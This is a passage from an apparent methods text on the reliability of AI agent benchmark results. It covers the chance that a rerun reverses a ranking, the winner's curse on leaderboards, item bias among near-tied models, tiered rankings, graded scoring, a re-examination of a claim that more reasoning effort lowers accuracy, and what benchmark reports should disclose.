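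Resampling tasks also leaves the scaffold unchanged. In the SWE-bench data of Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 29.8 percentage points and more than three times the spread of the top thirty submissions. The ranking of Agentless and EPAM's scaffold also reverses between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A claim about models in general therefore needs results from several scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a statistical model that averages over scaffolds and gives the probability that one model's ability exceeds another's. Ranking by raw scores would credit a model for the scaffolds it was tested with.

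### The chance that a rerun reverses the result

A simple formula gives the chance that a fresh test of similar tasks puts the other agent ahead:

chance of reversal = Φ( −D / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Here D is the observed gap, s₁ is its standard error, and s₂ is the standard error of the gap in the new test. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula combines the two standard errors because each observed gap differs from the true gap by its own random error. It also assumes that every true gap was equally plausible before the first test.

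In the example, s₁ is 7.0 points. A new test with 500 tasks has an s₂ of 2.2 points, so the combined standard error is 7.4 points. A 6-point lead is 0.81 times that error, which gives a chance of reversal of about 21%.

| New test | Standard error of its gap | Chance that B leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 fresh tasks | 7.0 points | 27% |
| 500 fresh tasks | 2.2 | 21% |
| Unlimited fresh tasks | 0 | 20% |

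Most of the uncertainty comes from the first test, so making the second one very large barely changes the forecast. A would have needed a lead of about 12 points on the original 50 tasks for the chance of reversal on 500 new tasks to fall below 5%. The formula accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and in single runs, but not for changes to the scaffold, memory limit or grader, so the true chance of reversal is often higher.

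### Why selection and small past effects raise the chance

People often know something before the test. If most changes of a certain kind have had small effects, a large observed gap is probably part luck. Suppose the true gaps in similar comparisons average zero and have a standard deviation of τ. As in a hierarchical model, the best estimate of the true gap is then

estimated gap = D × τ² / (τ² + s₁²)

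If τ is 3 points, the 6-point lead shrinks to an estimate of 0.9 points. The remaining uncertainty about the true gap is 2.8 points, and combining it with s₂ gives a 40% chance that B leads on 500 fresh tasks, compared with 21% without the prior evidence. τ has to be estimated from other comparisons, and the estimate will be rough if there are only a handful of them.

Choosing agents after seeing their scores has a similar effect, because the formula assumes they were chosen beforehand. If A is the highest-scoring of five versions, none of which is really better than B, the winner's curse alone gives A an average lead of 5.8 points on these 50 tasks. A 6-point lead would then be no reason to expect A to win again.

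The winner's curse inflates the top scores on leaderboards too. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by resampling. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly draw 268 of the 500 tasks, rank all 173 entries, and record how far the top entry's score in each draw exceeds its score on the full set. They multiply the average excess by √(268/500) to estimate the inflation on the full benchmark. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks avoids treating tiny observed gaps between the leaders as real.

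The main estimate of inflation for the two tied leaders is 0.90 points, which would lower their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. The comparison is only approximate because the estimate is for a later leaderboard than the ones on which most of those records were set.

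The correction works well on average. When Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of each benchmark and scored it on the other half, the average error across 14 benchmarks fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In simulations of SWE-bench Verified, the average inflation in the winner's score fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical size of the error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, so even a corrected score is uncertain.

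### Near ties and differential item functioning

Some tasks favour one kind of model over another even when the two are equally capable. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, or DIF. For example, a mathematics question about cricket would show DIF if pupils who know the game did better on it than pupils who are equally good at mathematics but don't. Similarly, a model family might do unusually well on a benchmark task because its training data covered the topic. A few such tasks can determine which of two otherwise equal models ranks higher.

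Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much this matters. They used the answers of thousands of language models from five families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi, to five benchmarks. For model m from family f on question i, their statistical model is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ability term + easiness of i + effect of family f on i

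The ability term allows for several kinds of ability. The size of a question's DIF is the difference between its largest and smallest family effects. Within each subject and difficulty band, the researchers kept the half of the questions with the least DIF and weighted them to preserve the original mix. To avoid choosing questions that suited the models under test, they selected the questions using models from half of the owners and scored the models from the other half.

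The overall rankings hardly changed, and 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families reversed. Reversals were far more common among pairs within 1 point of each other on the full benchmark. For comparison, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and mix.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
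| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models were nearly tied on the full benchmark, their order there predicted their order on the low-DIF questions barely better than chance. On WinoGrande, the low-DIF questions reversed the order of no more pairs than randomly chosen questions did.

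Family differences explain only part of the excess. On the four benchmarks where low-DIF questions had an effect, they also reversed more near ties between models of the same family than random questions did, by about 10 percentage points. No family gained consistently from the low-DIF questions. The low-DIF sets are a stress test, because the researchers chose them by the property most likely to disturb the order of models from different families. An ordinary new version of a benchmark would probably reverse fewer near ties.

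The study tested language models on benchmarks of 1,267 to 14,042 questions, so its percentages do not carry over to agents. Chance is a bigger problem on agent benchmarks. If two agents are 1 point apart on 500 tasks and disagree on 12% of them, the reversal formula gives a 32% chance that another 500 tasks would reverse their order. Few agent leaderboards could support a DIF analysis, which needs many agents from each family. For example, only 61 of the 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions that Liu and colleagues examined name a single model in a usable form.

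### Tiers instead of ranks

If the score differences between neighbouring agents are not statistically significant, a leaderboard can group the agents into tiers, where no agent is significantly worse than the top agent in its tier. The usual procedure is to go down the ranking, compare each agent with the top agent in the current tier, and start a new tier when an agent is significantly worse.

Because of the winner's curse, the leader's score is probably too high, and an ordinary statistical test finds too many differences. Dong and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the agents' labels within each task, which shows how large a gap luck can produce among that number of agents. In simulations with ten equally good agents, their method found a false difference 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for a simpler correction.

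This method places the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, which span 3.6 points, in a single tier. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The statistical test is reasonably sensitive, since it detects a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between adjacent agents in the current top ten is 1.4 points. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also form one tier.

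Even the number of tiers can depend on which tasks happen to be in the test set. When Dong and colleagues resampled the SWE-bench tasks, the top ten agents split into two tiers in 59% of the resamples. Resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy, which tends to widen the gaps between agents, so this result probably overstates the uncertainty about the number of tiers.

The rule matters at least as much. Three studies of SWE-bench Verified, using leaderboards from different months of 2026, give very different sizes for the leading tier:

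| Study | Rule | Agents in the leading tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Paired test against the leader, no correction | 8 |
| Liu and colleagues | The same test with a strict correction | 19 |
| Dong and colleagues | Shuffled labels, correction for all pairs | 23 |
| Xu and colleagues | 80% intervals for rank that share a position | 13 |
| Xu and colleagues | 99% intervals for rank that share a position | 29 |

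A stricter rule requires more evidence to separate two agents, so it produces larger tiers. A published tier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind it. A boundary between tiers also does not mark a real gap in ability. In the uncorrected grouping of Liu and colleagues, the last agent in the leading tier solved 382 tasks and the first in the next tier solved 378. A buyer can use tiers to rule out clearly weaker agents, then choose among the rest by cost or by testing them on the buyer's own tasks.

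Larger test sets with a wider spread of scores can still distinguish many systems. On the original SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks, where scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%, Liu and colleagues could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The median gap between neighbours was 42 tasks, compared with one task among the top thirty on Verified.

### Graded scores on ALE-Bench

Pass-or-fail grading loses information when solutions differ in quality. ALE-Bench consists of 40 problems from optimization contests, in which each program receives a score. The top ten models form three tiers on those scores. When Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the standard, the top ten formed a single tier. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and nearly half of all runs beat the median human, so pass-or-fail grading hid most of the differences among the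 top models.

Raising the pass mark is no solution on a fixed set of problems. With the contest winner as the standard, the top ten of the newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem. Dong and colleagues instead propose a graded score for valid solutions:

score = ln(J / J_base) / ln(J_ref / J_base), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3

J is the measured quantity, J_base is its value for a baseline and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, the baseline is the original program and the reference is twice as fast. A program 1.5 times as fast as the original scores 0.58, and one four times as fast scores 2. Scores are capped at 3 to prevent one extreme result from dominating the average, so a program 16 times as fast scores 3. Invalid solutions score zero.

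With this score, the top ten on ALE-Bench again form three tiers. The third tier is less certain because the benchmark has only 40 problems, but at least two tiers appeared in 99.6% of resamples.

Some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks could also be given graded scores. In one, the agent must speed up a database query, and the test measures the new running time but only checks it against a threshold. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks measure a quantity like this. They reran 13 of them. On a portfolio-optimization task, three models passed every time, but one typically achieved a 10.9-fold speed-up and the other two a 1.3-fold speed-up.

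Graded scores don't always separate agents better. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring separated the top ten agents into four tiers, while graded scoring separated them into three. Graded scoring is also hard to apply to most bug fixes, which have no natural quantity to measure. Graded rankings also reward qualities such as speed, which matter little to a team that needs any working solution.

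### Judging a claim about reasoning effort

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" among the surprising findings in its abstract. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, and more reasoning usually costs more. If the finding were true in general, buyers could save money and get better results by choosing a lower setting.

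The text of the paper gives a weaker version, that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. A count from the paper's result tables shows that accuracy fell in 17 combinations (47%, not a majority), stayed the same in 4 and rose in 15.

A sign test can check whether 17 falls against 15 rises is more than chance. It drops the four ties and treats each remaining combination as a coin toss, as McNemar's test treats discordant tasks. If falls and rises were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.86. Even if the ties counted as falls, 21 against 15 would give p = 0.41. The 36 combinations also share nine benchmarks and four models, so they carry less information than 36 independent tosses.

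Counting the directions of the changes ignores their size. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 points with more reasoning across the 36 combinations. The average change by model ranged from a rise of 4.1 points for o4-mini to a fall of 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1.

The benchmarks have between 33 and 307 tasks, and most results come from single runs. Only 3 of the 17 falls amount to at least six tasks, the minimum for a significant result, compared with 6 of the 15 rises. The clearest change is o4-mini's rise from 30.9% to 58.0% on the 307 tasks of USACO, which is too large for chance to explain even in the least favourable case.

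Grading errors may explain the largest drops in accuracy. On tau-bench Airline, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 22 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 12. Both ran in the Generalist scaffold, where Liu found that about half of the runs never reached the grader and were counted as failures. If more reasoning changed how often the agent ended a conversation early, it would change the score even if the agent's skill stayed the same. Without the three tau-bench comparisons, accuracy fell in 14 combinations and rose in 15.

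"Higher" reasoning meant different things for different models. For the Claude models, the paper compared no reasoning with a budget of 4,096 tokens. For o4-mini, it compared OpenAI's low and high settings, whose budgets OpenAI does not publish. The results provide little evidence about newer models or much larger budgets.

The evidence supports the paper's milder statement that more reasoning does not always improve accuracy, but not the abstract's claim that more reasoning usually lowers it.

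A rerun could settle the question for one model. The tester would run both settings on all 1,117 tasks of the nine benchmarks, with the same scaffolds and machines. They would alternate between the settings and confirm that every run reaches the grader. Under the variances assumed in the earlier examples, one run per task would be enough to detect an average change of about 4 points, and five runs per task would be enough to detect a change of about 2.2 points. Five runs per task at both settings would cost about $17,000 at the leaderboard's average costs, but much more for an expensive model.

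USACO and Online Mind2Web supply over half of those tasks, so the tester should also report results for each benchmark separately. If the claim is about benchmarks in general, each benchmark counts as a single observation, and at least eight of the nine would have to change in the same direction for a sign test to be significant.

### What a report has to disclose

Readers can make such checks only if the report contains enough detail. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) open with two published scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still did not know which score to cite. The two evaluations had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

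They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer or programming benchmarks. For each of five fields, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

| Field | What a report should state | Average of the eight agent papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Version, exact task list, version of the grader | 0.56 |
| Scaffold | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact container image | 0.44 |
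| Model settings | Provider, sampling settings, attempts per task, date | 0.56 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, price | 0.00 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type, by task | 0.31 |

The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 overall, and the older benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported what its runs cost or identified its container image by a digest, a code calculated from the image's contents. Some instead gave a name such as "latest", which can point to different software a year later.

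The date matters for a similar reason. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a provider that replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Anyone comparing runs from before and after the switch would have thought the runs used the same model.

The audit is a pilot, and small differences between its scores mean little. One person did the scoring, relying mainly on the abstract and the code's documentation for two of the agent papers. Some decisions look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper reports greedy decoding (temperature 0) and one attempt per task and got 0.5 for model settings, while AgentBench reports about the same and got 1. Leaving out the scaffold field, which does not apply to the older benchmarks, would lower the agent papers' average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that including it lowers the average.

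Full marks on all five fields would still not show whether a conclusion is likely to survive another test set. For that, a report also has to give:

- the verdict of every run on every task, with the task's repository or subject
- the number of runs per task and the share that reached the grader
- how many versions of the agent the developers tried, and on which tasks
- the kind of work that the score should represent
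- the standard error of the main gap and, for a ranking, the rule that defines its tiers

The individual verdicts are the most valuable item because readers can use them to calculate standard errors, tiers and chances of reversal. Publishing them takes almost no extra work, since the grader has already produced them. Liu and colleagues were able to audit 254 SWE-bench submissions without running any agents because the benchmark's maintainers publish the result of each task.
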